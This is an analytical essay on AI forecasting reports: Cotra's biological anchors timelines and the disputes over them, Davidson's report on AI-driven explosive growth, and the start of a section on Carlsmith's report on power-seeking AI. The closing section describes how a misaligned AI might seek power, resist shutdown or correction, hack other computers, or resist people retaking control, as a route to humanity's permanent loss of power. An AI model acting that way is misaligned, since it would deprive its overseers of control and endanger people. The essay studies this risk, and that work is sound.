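In 2040 the training run costs twelve times what anyone would pay. It becomes affordable in about 2049, or somewhat earlier in the full model, where spending keeps growing. Since this run is the anchor's median estimate, the anchor contributes about half of its 30% weight, or 15 percentage points, to the probability for 2050.

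Combining all the anchors gave Cotra a probability of about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The model covers only the cost of training. She thought it was too optimistic about the near future, because regulation or other bottlenecks might cause delays, and too pessimistic about later decades, because researchers would probably have found other routes to transformative AI by then.

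### Cotra's revision in 2022

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast ten years earlier, to about 2040. She raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and gave 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050.

The most important reason was that she had lowered her bar for transformative AI. She had originally pictured a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because faster AI research would soon produce systems that automate the rest. If human researchers would need ten years to build an artificial scientist, automated helpers that made them ten times as fast would cut that to one year.

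This also changed her view of the horizon. She had assumed that a transformative model must learn unfamiliar skills as quickly as a person, which seemed to require long training episodes. But an AI programmer could have an enormous effect without that ability, so she gave more weight to just scaling up language models, whose horizon is about one second.

She also corrected her estimate of the price of computation in 2020, which was nearly ten times cheaper than she had assumed. A better chip had come out almost immediately after the report, large companies paid less than the rental price she had used, and engineers were getting more out of each chip. In the worked example, this correction alone raises the affordable total in 2040 to 2.6 × 10^31 FLOP, just short of the median requirement, and brings the crossing forward by almost a decade.

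Some evidence pointed the other way. Companies had turned language models into useful products more slowly than she expected, and a 2022 result from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed that large models need more data than her formula allowed.

Cotra said the main changes came out of discussions with Carl Shulman, Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo, and she also credited Tom Davidson's research on how investment speeds up progress. All four worked on AI forecasting or safety and had argued with her about particular assumptions. She still rejected the idea, common among people with very short timelines, that researchers might stumble on a "deep core of intelligence" and cause a sudden jump.

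The revision is also relevant to Yudkowsky's later charge that such beliefs controlled the foundation's funding. Cotra wrote that shorter timelines should, in theory, move money toward AI risk and away from other causes. This ten-year change did not move any money, because the foundation already wanted to spend more on AI than it could find and evaluate grants for.

### Yudkowsky's attack and Karnofsky's defence

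Interest in the draft was concentrated on LessWrong, where more than a hundred posts and comments link to the announcement. A moderator also posted a copy on the effective altruism forum with Cotra's permission, but it has no comments.

Eliezer Yudkowsky published the best-known criticism of the forecast, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, in late 2021. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit he had co-founded, which had received grants from Open Philanthropy, the forecast's funder. His essay is very long and partly takes the form of a dialogue with an invented opponent who begs him to be humbler. Yudkowsky argued that someone who doesn't understand how to build general intelligence can't learn how much computation it would take by counting operations in brains or worms, and that averaging several such counts doesn't help if none of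 them has any connection to the answer.

He also argued that transformative AI should come sooner than the report suggested, either because deep learning pays off early or because something replaces it. If present techniques would need until the 2050s, many talented people would spend the intervening decades looking for better ones, and they would probably succeed. Astral Codex Ten notes that he offered few numbers of his own. The closest he came was a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, at even odds on 2030, which he did not make entirely seriously.

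Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, replied on 23 December 2021, so the funder was defending its own employee's paid work. He defended the method as a way to put bounds on timelines and denied that it was meant to pinpoint a date. Some months earlier, in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary for general readers on his personal blog, Cold Takes, he had, with caveats, called the biological anchors forecast the most informative one he knew for transformative AI.

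There is a good case for that reading, because training one enormous model with 2020 techniques is a brute-force approach. If it would work by a given year, a cleverer approach should work by then too. Epoch AI describes Cotra's question as a "soft upper bound" on the wider question of when transformative AI will arrive, so an arrival in 2030 would not contradict a bound in the 2050s.

But defending the forecast as an upper bound gives up much of what made the report useful. Cotra published a probability for every year, including an 8% chance by 2030, and a funder dividing a budget needs to know whether that 8% is roughly right. Yudkowsky could have accepted the upper bound without changing his mind. He complained that people would plan around the middle of the distribution, and an upper bound gives them no reason to do that.

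Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Astral Codex Ten earns money from subscriptions, reviewed the dispute in 2022. He drew on summaries by Karnofsky and the AI researcher Rohin Shah to explain the model and Yudkowsky's attack on it to a much larger audience. In his title, he called the method a trick that might or might not work. He offered no new estimates of the model's inputs, but he made the structure of the argument easy to follow for people who would never open the report.

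### Most detailed critics thought the forecast too late

Like Yudkowsky, most of the critics Cotra heard from thought her timelines were too long. In her 2022 update she wrote that she had heard this constantly for two years and had almost never heard that they were too short. She found this odd, since economists, most machine-learning researchers and nearly everybody else would probably have said they were too short. She admitted that she felt less curious about their objections than she thought she should, and that she spent far more time picturing a fast future than a slow one.

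Some readers accepted the framework but favored an earlier date. Kokotajlo, who later led the scenario forecast *AI 2027*, recalls replacing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet with his own estimate and getting a median of about 2030. One of the most enthusiastic early commenters on the announcement compared the framework to a proper climate model, and also asked for much lower estimates of the computation needed.

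The largest group whose answers implied a later date were superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) recruited by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions. In 2022 the institute asked them several questions close enough to Cotra's inputs for the answers to replace them. Hadshar put their median answers into Cotra's model, which moved the date to about 2090.

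| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters, 2022 | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costliest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | above $35 million by 2023 |
| Doubling time of that spending | about 2.5 years from 2025 | 8.4 years | |
| Halving time of computing prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | near Cotra's rate up to 2025 |
| Halving time of the requirement, from better algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 0.75 years (2022 estimate), about 0.6 (2025 estimate) |

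Different assumptions about spending accounted for most of the gap between Cotra's dates and the superforecasters'. Many superforecasters applied a modest multiplier to current costs, while Cotra asked what companies could afford if the prize were large enough. Her approach did better: someone exceeded the superforecasters' spending figure for 2024 a year early, even though they had made their forecast two years after her report and with more data. Some superforecasters had also used an outdated table of chip prices, so the future prices they forecast were higher than those already on the market.

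The superforecasters came closer than Cotra on algorithms, though the comparison is loose because their question covered only image recognition. The 2090 date also makes them seem to agree with the model more than they did. With their inputs, Cotra's model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance that by 2070 there would be a year in which world output rises more than 15% above its previous peak. They evidently doubted something that the three substituted inputs don't capture.

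This lopsided criticism fits titotal's account of the critics' motives. People who expected AI soon thought a forecast of 2050 was dangerously late and tried to correct it, while those who thought the whole subject was remote had no reason to examine the spreadsheet until an institute invited them to.

### Which inputs held up

In February 2026 Alexander returned to the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* By then most forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and he thought a median in the 2050s looked about twenty years too late. Nobody can score the forecast yet because the date of transformative AI is still unknown, but its inputs are easier to check.

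Alexander drew on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the assumptions in Cotra's model and Davidson's later one with Epoch AI's figures for 2020 to 2025. Both forecasters came close on willingness to spend and the price of computation. Alexander was right to call this impressive, since they made the estimates before the boom in data centres. They ignored the lengthening of training runs, but their more serious error was underestimating progress in algorithms. They expected better algorithms to make computation about 1.3 times as effective each year, while Crox's figure was 3.0.

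The two forecasters had expected effective computation, meaning physical computation multiplied by the gain from algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year. After six years, the faster rate produces a total almost 700 times larger.

Cotra's adjustment for the difficulty of a general task explains less than a third of the shortfall in her forecast of algorithmic progress. Had she used the 16-month halving time from the image-recognition study unchanged, she would have forecast an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year, still far below 3.0. Alexander blames the choice of evidence. Later research found that the apparent speed of progress varies tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching a 2012 image classifier had become an easy task.

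She had told readers about this weakness, writing that of the four main components of her model, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress." Most of her effort had gone into the anchors. Alexander thinks these turned out to matter little, because the extreme ones cancel out and the result barely changes if only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days remains. Hadshar warns that the model is very sensitive to the distribution of requirements. The two statements are compatible because the forecast date depends heavily on the centre of that distribution, which stays the same when anchors are removed evenly from both ends.

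Alexander also compares the horizon bands with data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. He rules out the shortest band because AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds, yet they have not transformed the world. The comparison is looser than he suggests, because METR measures how long a task would take a person, whereas Cotra's horizon is how long a model waits for useful feedback during training. A model trained on quick feedback might still carry out long tasks.

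When Crox put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's model, it gave 2030 for AGI. Alexander infers that correcting one parameter, or at most two, would have made Cotra's forecast look prophetic. Her published assumptions make this doubtful. She limited the gain from algorithms to about 1,000-fold for the medium-horizon anchor, and progress at 3.0-fold a year would reach that limit in a little over six years. In the worked example, algorithms reach the limit by 2040 anyway and the model becomes affordable only in about 2049, so faster algorithmic progress would not bring that date forward. An early date from this anchor requires either a higher limit as well as faster progress, or faster algorithmic progress combined with cheaper hardware and larger budgets.

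Without a ceiling on algorithmic progress, the calculation supports Alexander. The medium-horizon anchor requires 10^11 times the computation used for GPT-3. Growth of 10.7-fold a year would reach that in just under eleven years, in about 2031, and growth of 3.6-fold a year would reach it in about 2040. But algorithms would have to improve more than 100,000-fold along the way, a hundred times more than Cotra thought possible for that anchor. Unless progress stalls soon, she underestimated how far algorithms might improve as well as how fast.

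### Disputes over the retrospective

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports that David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of the blog, found a different fault, in the penalty Cotra had applied for human engineering being less efficient than nature. She estimated that AI was about 2.5 orders of magnitude (roughly 300 times) less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. Her evidence included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and of solar panels with leaves.

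Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the machine learning of 2020. They would have given about the same penalty in 2000 or 2040, even though algorithms improve enormously over such a period. The penalty was supposed to describe the algorithms of one particular year, and the model then improved it year by year from there, so if it fits no particular year, the starting point is arbitrary. Alexander thought the objection was new and asked whether everybody had missed it.

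Removing the entire penalty would bring the date forward by about six years at the growth rates Cotra assumed from 2025, and by two to three years at the rates Crox reported. The fault is smaller than the error in algorithmic progress but large enough to matter, and it had been in a public document for more than five years.

On 15 February 2026, a writer on LessWrong disputed Alexander's verdict that the method had nearly worked. The writer accepted that rough estimates can succeed. If you multiply five guesses, each wrong by about a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the product is usually within a factor of five of the true value. But the writer argued that a single wildly wrong guess ruins the result.

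This author thinks the evolution anchor should have been a warning, since most of the computation it counts took place in nematodes, which have no evident bearing on how human intelligence arose. Alexander says that the extreme anchors cancel out. The author responds by imagining an economist who forecasts ordinary growth but assigns a 10% chance to the return of Christ and 10% to the arrival of generous aliens. Those extremes also cancel out, but anybody would lose confidence in the rest of the forecast. The author says the analogy is exaggerated, but it exposes a weakness in Alexander's defence, because an average can be sensible even when the reasoning behind its parts is poor.

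The two writers also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's new paradigm arrived. Since about 2024, AI companies have improved their models a lot by letting them compute for longer while answering, which is separate from training. The LessWrong author considers this the kind of change Yudkowsky predicted, because progress sped up while training runs grew more slowly than before. Alexander thinks it is too small to count. A commenter under the reply agreed, arguing that extra computation at answering time soon costs more than hiring people. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right about the direction, but for the less interesting of his two reasons, because deep learning itself produced results early.

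Alexander ends by declaring Cotra wrong and Yudkowsky right. This is generous to Yudkowsky, who published almost no numbers and risked little. But Cotra's 2020 model gave transformative AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the median date that people around Alexander now predict, and no one reading it then would have planned for such an early arrival.

### Short objections and long replies

The objections that would have helped most in 2020 were short and concerned one input, the rate of algorithmic progress. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued mainly that Cotra's conclusion depended on Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computing. Alexander considers that argument mistaken. Nostalgebraist added, almost in passing, that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on one paper about image classifiers, after admitting she had done little research, and complained that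 she had spent her time on the wrong things. In a short comment on Cotra's 2022 update, a reader brought up the same input, having heard from Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI that newer data suggested efficiency was doubling every year.

Marius Hobbhahn, who now leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had also expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, with two more years of data. He explained that the error had such a large effect because Cotra's model gave the anchors wide distributions but used single numbers for the speed of algorithmic progress and the fall in prices. This made the model overconfident, and a range of plausible speeds would have put more probability on early dates.

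None of this criticism required fourteen months of salaried work. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, posted in February 2022, likewise starts from Cotra's statement that she had spent little time on prices, algorithms and spending, and finds disagreement about them unsurprising. Her candour made such criticism easy, because a reader could find the weakest input without checking the other 200 pages.

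Yudkowsky's objection to the method was a reason to distrust the precise date and to expect an earlier one, and on present evidence both were good advice. But it gave Cotra nothing specific to change, because if the anchors are meaningless, there is no better number to enter. Her 2022 reasons for revising her forecast all concern definitions and inputs that someone could argue about one at a time.

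Kokotajlo and a critic later argued over whether that kind of correction is useful. The critic asked why anyone should trust a method that produces 2030 or 2050 depending on who fills in the spreadsheet, and suspected that people start with a date and then choose parameters that produce it. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his own intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe. His group, the AI Futures Project, has since replaced the biological part of Cotra's model with an estimate of the computation needed for an automated programmer, based on METR's measurements of real systems. The group still compares supply with demand, as Cotra did.

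Readers could see in 2020 that one study of image classifiers was thin support for a forecast running to 2100, and some guessed that progress would be faster. But showing that the figure was nearer 3.0 than 1.3 took years of new AI systems and a research group with enough staff to measure them.

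## The report on AI and explosive economic growth

Cotra tied transformative AI to growth in gross world product of roughly 20% to 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. If economists had strong reasons to expect growth of about 3% a year for the rest of the century, her forecast would have to be wrong. Karnofsky prompted Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson to investigate whether they did, and Cotra guided this test of her own forecast throughout.

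*Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021), a summary for readers without a background in economics, describes what growth of 30% a year would be like. The world economy would double every two to three years instead of every 20 to 30. Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to electrify, and at ten times the speed they would have taken seven years. To drive such growth, AI would have to be able to replace people in most jobs, including scientific research, starting businesses and running factories. Davidson adds that growth this fast would not necessarily be good for anyone.

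### Why AI could make growth accelerate

Economists usually model output as the result of labour, capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) and ideas. A common version is

*Y* = *A* × *K*^α × *L*^(1−α)

where *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *K* is capital, *L* is labour, and α is capital's share of income, recently about 0.4. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output, because it amounts to building a second copy of every factory and staffing it. Ideas differ from the other two inputs because both factories can use the same design at once. If technology improves as well, output more than doubles.

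An input is "accumulable" if more output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable because firms invest part of what they earn. For most of history labour was too, since more food meant more people, and more people had more ideas about how to grow food. Davidson argues that this loop made growth speed up over thousands of years, and that it ended in about 1880, when people in richer countries began having fewer children as they grew wealthier. With labour no longer responding to output, doubling capital raises output by only about 32%, which is too little to keep growth accelerating.

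AI that could do any job would restore the loop, because firms could then build workers as they build machines. Doubling everything that investment can increase would more than double output, and reinvesting the extra output would make each doubling faster than the last. Models designed to explain twentieth-century growth often give a similar result when economists add the assumption that AI can do any job. In a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, replacing all labour with computers raises growth from 4.3% a year to 45%.

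The historical half of the argument is less secure. Davidson cites a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had been cut off from one another since about 10,000 BC. Their technology in 1500 ranked in the order of their original populations, as the loop would produce. But there are only five regions, and Davidson concedes that Eurasia may have led because it started with better plants and animals to domesticate. Most papers on very long-run growth describe a single jump around the industrial revolution instead of a steady acceleration, and they give less reason to expect AI to cause another.

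### Roodman's model of long-run growth

Davidson's report builds on a model by his colleague David Roodman, who fitted one equation to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BC. Without its random term and a negligible term for depreciation, it is

d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*^(1+*e*)

where *a* is a constant and *e* determines whether growth speeds up. Dividing both sides by *Y* gives the growth rate, *g* = *aY*^*e*. If *e* is zero, growth is constant. If *e* is positive, a larger economy grows faster, and the growth rate follows the path

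*g*(*t*) = *g*₀ / (1 − *e* × *g*₀ × *t*)

where *g*₀ is the starting rate and *t* is the number of years. The table uses a starting rate of 3% and an *e* of 0.5, which are illustrative values and not Roodman's estimates.

| Years from the start | Growth rate | Size of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 |
| 20 | 4.3% | 2 |
| 40 | 7.5% | 6 |
| 50 | 12% | 16 |
| 60 | 30% | 100 |

Growth reaches 30% after 60 years, and less than seven years later the equation gives infinite output. Critics take this as proof that such models are absurd. Davidson answers that a model can be accurate up to a point and then fail, and that physical limits would stop the process long before output became infinite. He is right that the infinity doesn't refute the model, but his answer doesn't show that growth could reach 30% before hitting those limits.

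Roodman's own version gives an earlier date, with a median of 2043 for the first year of explosive growth. Davidson reports a fitted exponent of about 0.55, close to the illustrative value, so the exponent explains little of the difference. The starting point explains most of it, because the fitted model predicted that the world economy would be growing by 7.1% in 2020. With that rate and Roodman's exponent, the simplified equation reaches 30% growth in about 20 years.

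The economy was growing at about half that speed. Roodman's model also underestimated growth in 1820, 1870 and 1913, then overestimated it at every data point from 1990 to 2019. It treats these errors as independent random shocks, so after decades of slow growth it still predicts an immediate return to the trend.

Davidson built an alternative model that starts from the world's current growth rate. Each time output rises by 60%, the model multiplies the growth rate by a factor drawn at random from past changes, with recent changes more likely to be drawn. Its median date for explosive growth is 2093, with a 10% chance by 2036 and a 15% chance that it never happens. He thought this version probably overcorrected.

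Neither model allows for people having fewer children as they get richer, so Davidson did not trust either extrapolation by default. He relied on the mechanism only in a world where AI can replace workers. His theory predicts steady growth in a world without such AI, which matches the record since 1900. The explanation is coherent, but it means the twentieth century offers no direct test of what would happen with such AI.

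Economists who forecast growth to 2100 mostly use data from after 1900 and assume steady technical progress, which rules out explosive growth. Davidson also looked at a survey of growth experts, who all put the chance that income per person would grow by more than 6% a year on average until 2100 below 10%. He considered their answers the best evidence that conventional forecasting offered against his view. But the survey had no questions about AI, and the experts rated their own expertise six out of ten on average.

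### Ideas that get harder to find

Each improvement in technology seems to take more research than the last. Over the past 80 years the number of researchers has grown exponentially, while income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate. A sceptic can argue that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty.

Davidson's reply is that his models already include it, and one of them shows exactly how much it matters. Growth accelerates without limit if

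β / (1 − α) > 1 − φ

Here α and β are the shares of accumulable inputs in producing goods and in producing ideas, and φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. The lower φ is, the faster ideas get harder to find. Davidson used a pessimistic estimate of −2 for φ, based on a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so the left side has to exceed 3.

| Case | α and β | Left side | Needed |
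|---|---|---|---|
| Capital's recent share | 0.4 | 0.67 | more than 3 |
| Threshold | 0.75 | 3 | more than 3 |
| AI replaces all labour, land keeps a tenth | 0.9 | 9 | more than 3 |

In this model, the present economy is far from explosive growth, but an economy without human labour is well past the threshold for it, even with the pessimistic estimate. Diminishing returns to research therefore weaken Davidson's argument much less than they first seem to.

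The result depends on AI replacing people in factories and services as well as in laboratories. If AI automates only research, while workers remain essential to making goods, the condition becomes β > 1 − φ. Here 1 − φ is 3, and no plausible share is that large. Davidson expected automated researchers to work out how to automate everything else, but this is a conjecture about how easily research leads to robots and factories, and it doesn't follow from the equations. He also noted that progress in computer hardware and machine-learning software has met much milder diminishing returns, with estimates of φ of 0.8 for hardware and 0.85 for software.

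Economic statistics also showed little sign of an approaching growth explosion. The economist William Nordhaus devised seven tests of whether information technology was pushing the American economy towards one. Five were negative, and the other two suggested that it might happen around 2100 if trends continued. Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth before 2040 and left it almost unchanged for later decades.

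### How Davidson reached his probabilities

Davidson's report puts the probability of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. He got this figure by multiplying a more than 30% chance that capable enough AI arrives in time by a more than one-in-three chance that it then causes explosive growth. These are lower bounds. In an appendix, he estimates the actual probability of explosive growth at about 30%, but warns that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%.

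The appendix shows where the 30% comes from. Davidson put the chance of a "virtual worker", AI that can do anything a top-quality remote employee can, at about 45% by 2080. If it arrived, he thought there was an 80% chance that it would tend to cause explosive growth and a 75% chance that no unexpected bottleneck would prevent it. Multiplying the three gives 27%, and he added a little for explosive growth from causes other than AI.

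Davidson gave Cotra's forecast 70% of the weight in his estimate for the virtual worker and split the rest between a survey of AI researchers and his own study of other technologies. He used a figure closer to her low estimate than to her best guess. Dropping her forecast and weighting the other two sources equally would cut the final probability from about 28% to about 19%. So the report can show that economics doesn't rule out her conclusion, but it gives her only limited independent support because its own probability depends heavily on her work.

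Davidson thought a slowdown was the most likely single outcome, at about 40%, because slower population growth would mean fewer new researchers. One forum reader commented that Davidson seemed more sceptical about explosive growth than most people at Open Philanthropy.

The 75% figure had the least support. Davidson listed several possible bottlenecks (regulation, mining and transport, slow experiments, and people's need for time to adjust) and wrote that he had spent very little time on the issue. His most detailed critic focused on this part of the argument.

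### Benjamin Jones on bottlenecks

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy. With Philippe Aghion and Chad Jones, he had written the 2017 paper from which Davidson took a central model and some of the best objections to his own thesis. Benjamin Jones praised the report as balanced and clear. He declined to name a probability but called growth of 30% very unlikely.

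Jones began with Davidson's historical argument that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, and so might rise tenfold again, to 30%. He objected that the ratio depends on the ancient growth rate, which nobody knows. If that rate was 0.03%, growth rose a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the increase was infinite, but nobody would conclude that infinite growth is possible. The robust fact is that growth once rose by about three percentage points, and an increase of 27 points has no precedent.

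Davidson agreed that this made him less inclined to rely on the ratio. He still thought it useful against anyone who dismisses 30% growth out of hand, and imagined an economist in 1600 using Jones's reasoning to dismiss 3%. The published report nevertheless presents the tenfold argument with full confidence and lists the objection about unprecedented growth among the unconvincing ones. Jones's argument is stronger, because the example from 1600 shows that unprecedented growth can happen but doesn't show how likely it is to happen again.

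Jones then asked what the growth would consist of. He estimated that 25 years at 30% would make people about 1,000 times richer (compounding gives roughly 700). Americans' incomes today are only about 100 times the level needed to avoid starvation. Such growth would also make existing equipment and skills worthless within a few years, and airline owners and pilots would try to stop it.

In reply, Davidson looked for ways the economy could grow without much new infrastructure. Average world income is about $10,000 a year, and some people consume $1 million. Raising everyone to that level would multiply output by 100, which takes about 18 years at 30% annual growth. AI systems with expert skills could also provide enormous quantities of medical care, legal services, teaching and business advice, and could coach plumbers and factory workers on the job.

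Jones answered that this had changed the subject. Poor countries mostly fail to use existing technology because of problems such as corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and he saw no explanation of how AI would remove them. Davidson responded that a lack of skilled people is also part of the problem, and that AI could supply the skills. That seems a fair partial answer, but it falls well short of showing how people could reach $1 million each.

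The main disagreement was over bottlenecks. When an industry becomes very productive, its prices fall and it shrinks as a share of the economy. Jones gave the example of an Illinois farmer who in 2018 harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. Farming was once about half of American output and is now a couple of percent, so even a huge improvement there hardly affects the total. Computing has improved by more than 30% a year for decades, while growth in the wider economy has slowed. Growth increasingly depends on the things people want and are still bad at producing. Self-driving cars, for instance, would replace drivers, but adding more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster.

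Jones calculated that if AI did half of all tasks and became infinitely productive at them, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson redid the calculation with what he understood to be the standard value and got a fourfold increase.

The two answers differ because of one parameter, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing makes up for a shortage of another. If a fraction *f* of tasks becomes infinitely productive and output on the rest stays the same, total output is multiplied by

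(1 − *f*)^(−σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity. Davidson used two-thirds. Jones's answer corresponds to about 0.37. The last row of the table uses the requirement in Davidson's appendix that explosive growth continue for more than ten years.

| | Davidson's value (0.67) | Value implied by Jones's result (0.37) |
|---|---|---|
| Output after AI takes over half of all tasks | 4 times as large | 1.5 times as large |
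| How long that gain could sustain 30% growth | about 5 years | about 1.5 years |
| Share of tasks AI must take over for ten years at 30% | 73% | 99% |

Davidson's figure implies that AI could leave a quarter of the economy untouched and still produce a decade of explosive growth, while Jones's implies that it would have to do practically everything. The calculation is crude, since displaced workers would move to the remaining tasks and raise output there, and AI might invent products that people want more. But it shows that the dispute depends on something economists can try to measure, and that neither man's conclusion follows from the growth models alone.

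Jones also changed his view slightly. He thought 30% growth for a century was practically the same as an infinite explosion, since it would multiply income by 250 billion, but he allowed that a burst of perhaps a decade was more plausible. Davidson agreed that explosive growth becomes less plausible the longer it is supposed to last. He accepted that political resistance might cause significant delay, but argued that one permissive region would be enough for explosive growth, because others would copy it or fall behind.

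### The other reviewers

Davidson thanks the academic economists Jones, Chad Jones, Dietrich Vollrath and Paul Gaggl for comments, and credits Anton Korinek, Jakub Growiec, Philip Trammell, Ben Garfinkel, Carl Shulman and Roodman with reviewing drafts in depth. The acknowledgements mention no fees, so it is unclear whether the foundation paid any of them. Roodman was Davidson's colleague at the foundation, so at least one review was internal.

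The report relies on work by many of these people. Davidson assessed Roodman's model, used several of Chad Jones's, and cited a proof by Growiec that steady exponential growth requires very exact conditions in a wide class of models. He also drew heavily on a draft of *Economic growth under transformative AI*, in which two of the in-depth reviewers, Trammell and Korinek, put the scattered models of AI and growth into a common framework. Trammell worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and Korinek at the University of Virginia. The panel was therefore unusually able to catch technical mistakes, but people who build models of AI and growth are also more likely than most economists to think explosive growth is worth studying.

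Open Philanthropy published the reviews of those who gave permission, noting that the report had changed significantly after some of the reviews were written. The note doesn't list the changes, but a few effects of the reviews are visible in the report. Korinek suggested that a virtual economy of AI systems might grow at 30% while the human economy it trades with does not. Davidson cites this in the report and used it again in answering Jones. Garfinkel had examined whether growth accelerated before the industrial revolution and reached a different conclusion from Davidson's. The report describes his view and lists the disagreement among the questions for further research.

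### Later work with and without the foundation's money

In September 2023 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI examined the same question in an academic paper. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* examines why growth might, or might not, become about ten times as fast once advanced AI is in wide use. Erdil and Besiroglu gave three reasons to expect explosive growth: an AI workforce would restore increasing returns, it could expand very quickly, and rapid automation would add a great deal of output. They also considered nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks in production and the laws of physics. They found explosive growth plausible if AI can substitute broadly for human labour, but thought high confidence was not yet justified.

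This reply was comparable in depth to the 2021 report and gave far more attention to the obstacles that Davidson had treated briefly. But Open Philanthropy supported the project, and Davidson, Shulman and Korinek all gave feedback on it. The reply's agreement with the 2021 report is therefore weaker evidence than agreement from researchers with no connection to that report.

The same year, Asterisk, a magazine with roots in effective altruism, published a debate between Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy. Besiroglu thought explosive growth much more likely than Clancy did, and Clancy stressed the practical obstacles that slow the spread of any new technology. Clancy ran Open Philanthropy's programme on innovation policy, and the foundation had also funded Besiroglu's research. This suggests that the foundation did not fund only one view, though it also means that both sides of the debate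 depended on the same funder.

Economists outside this circle have mostly asked other questions. Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in a 2025 paper that AI would raise productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years. People often cite this estimate as a rebuttal of forecasts like Davidson's, but Acemoglu assumed AI would take over only a small share of tasks in that time. Davidson's model also predicts modest growth under that assumption.

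In 2025, Pascual Restrepo of Yale University started from the opposite assumption, that computers can do all economically valuable work. In his model, computers eventually take over every task that would otherwise hold back growth, and output then expands with the supply of computing power. This supports Davidson's claim that labour would stop being a bottleneck. Whether growth would keep accelerating depends on how fast the supply of computing power can grow.

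### Why so few economists answered unasked

University economists had salaries and suitable models, and they could have replied without the months of preparation that a critic of Cotra's neuroscience would need. In a short review and follow-up, Jones identified the parameter on which much of the disagreement depends. Davidson got answers of this quality when he asked for them, but detailed unsolicited replies are much harder to find.

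Lack of motive explains this better than lack of pay. An economist gains little from correcting a report on a foundation's website, and from economists' point of view this one contained little new to refute. Its central claim was that growth could explode if machines replaced all labour, which several economists had already shown. Four years before Davidson wrote, Aghion, Jones and Jones had also published the argument that bottlenecks could limit growth.

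Davidson added a probability, which came mostly from forecasts of when AI would be able to do people's jobs. Growth economists have no special knowledge of when that will happen. Economics does offer other ways to approach the question, and Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow later tried one using interest rates. Davidson's open questions included why experts seem to rule out explosive growth and what they think of his arguments. Jones answered the first by saying that he expected AI to leave many essential tasks undone, which is a judgement about technology as much as about economics.

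## The report on power-seeking AI and its solicited reviews

Cotra and Davidson tried to estimate when AI might transform the world and how fast the economy would then grow, but neither of them addressed whether people would still be in charge. Carlsmith (2021) took up that question in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He chose that year because many of his readers can expect to live to see whether he was right. His main text is about 50 pages long, a quarter the length of Cotra's report. Open Philanthropy then sent outside reviewers a questionnaire about Carlsmith's report, and twelve of them let the foundation publish their answers.

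### The systems Carlsmith was worried about

Carlsmith's argument concerns only AI systems with three properties, which he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). "Advanced capability" means outperforming the best humans at some task that brings real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. "Agentic planning" means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. "Strategic awareness" means that this model represents fairly accurately what the system would gain from power over people. An APS system need not be better than people at everything, and the argument doesn't require AI to improve suddenly or one system to dominate the world.

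The argument also covers only unintended behaviour that comes from a fault in the system's objectives, which Carlsmith calls "misaligned". A trading program that loses money because it misjudges a share price is incompetent, but it still has the objective its designers intended. Carlsmith compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company, as opposed to one giving a bad presentation.

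Misaligned behaviour can be harmful without threatening humanity. Carlsmith imagines an AI system running an electrical grid that, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. The other town may suffer badly, but the harm is limited to that town. The system becomes much more dangerous if it hacks into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or resists when people try to take back control of the grid.

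### Why power helps with most goals

Carlsmith expects a capable planner with flawed objectives to seek power by default, because power is useful for achieving almost anything. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to adopt the same means. Whatever its goal, a system will usually achieve it better if it keeps running, nobody changes the goal, and it has more money, computers and technology. Carlsmith suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has, since more options make it more likely that one leads to an outcome the agent prefers.

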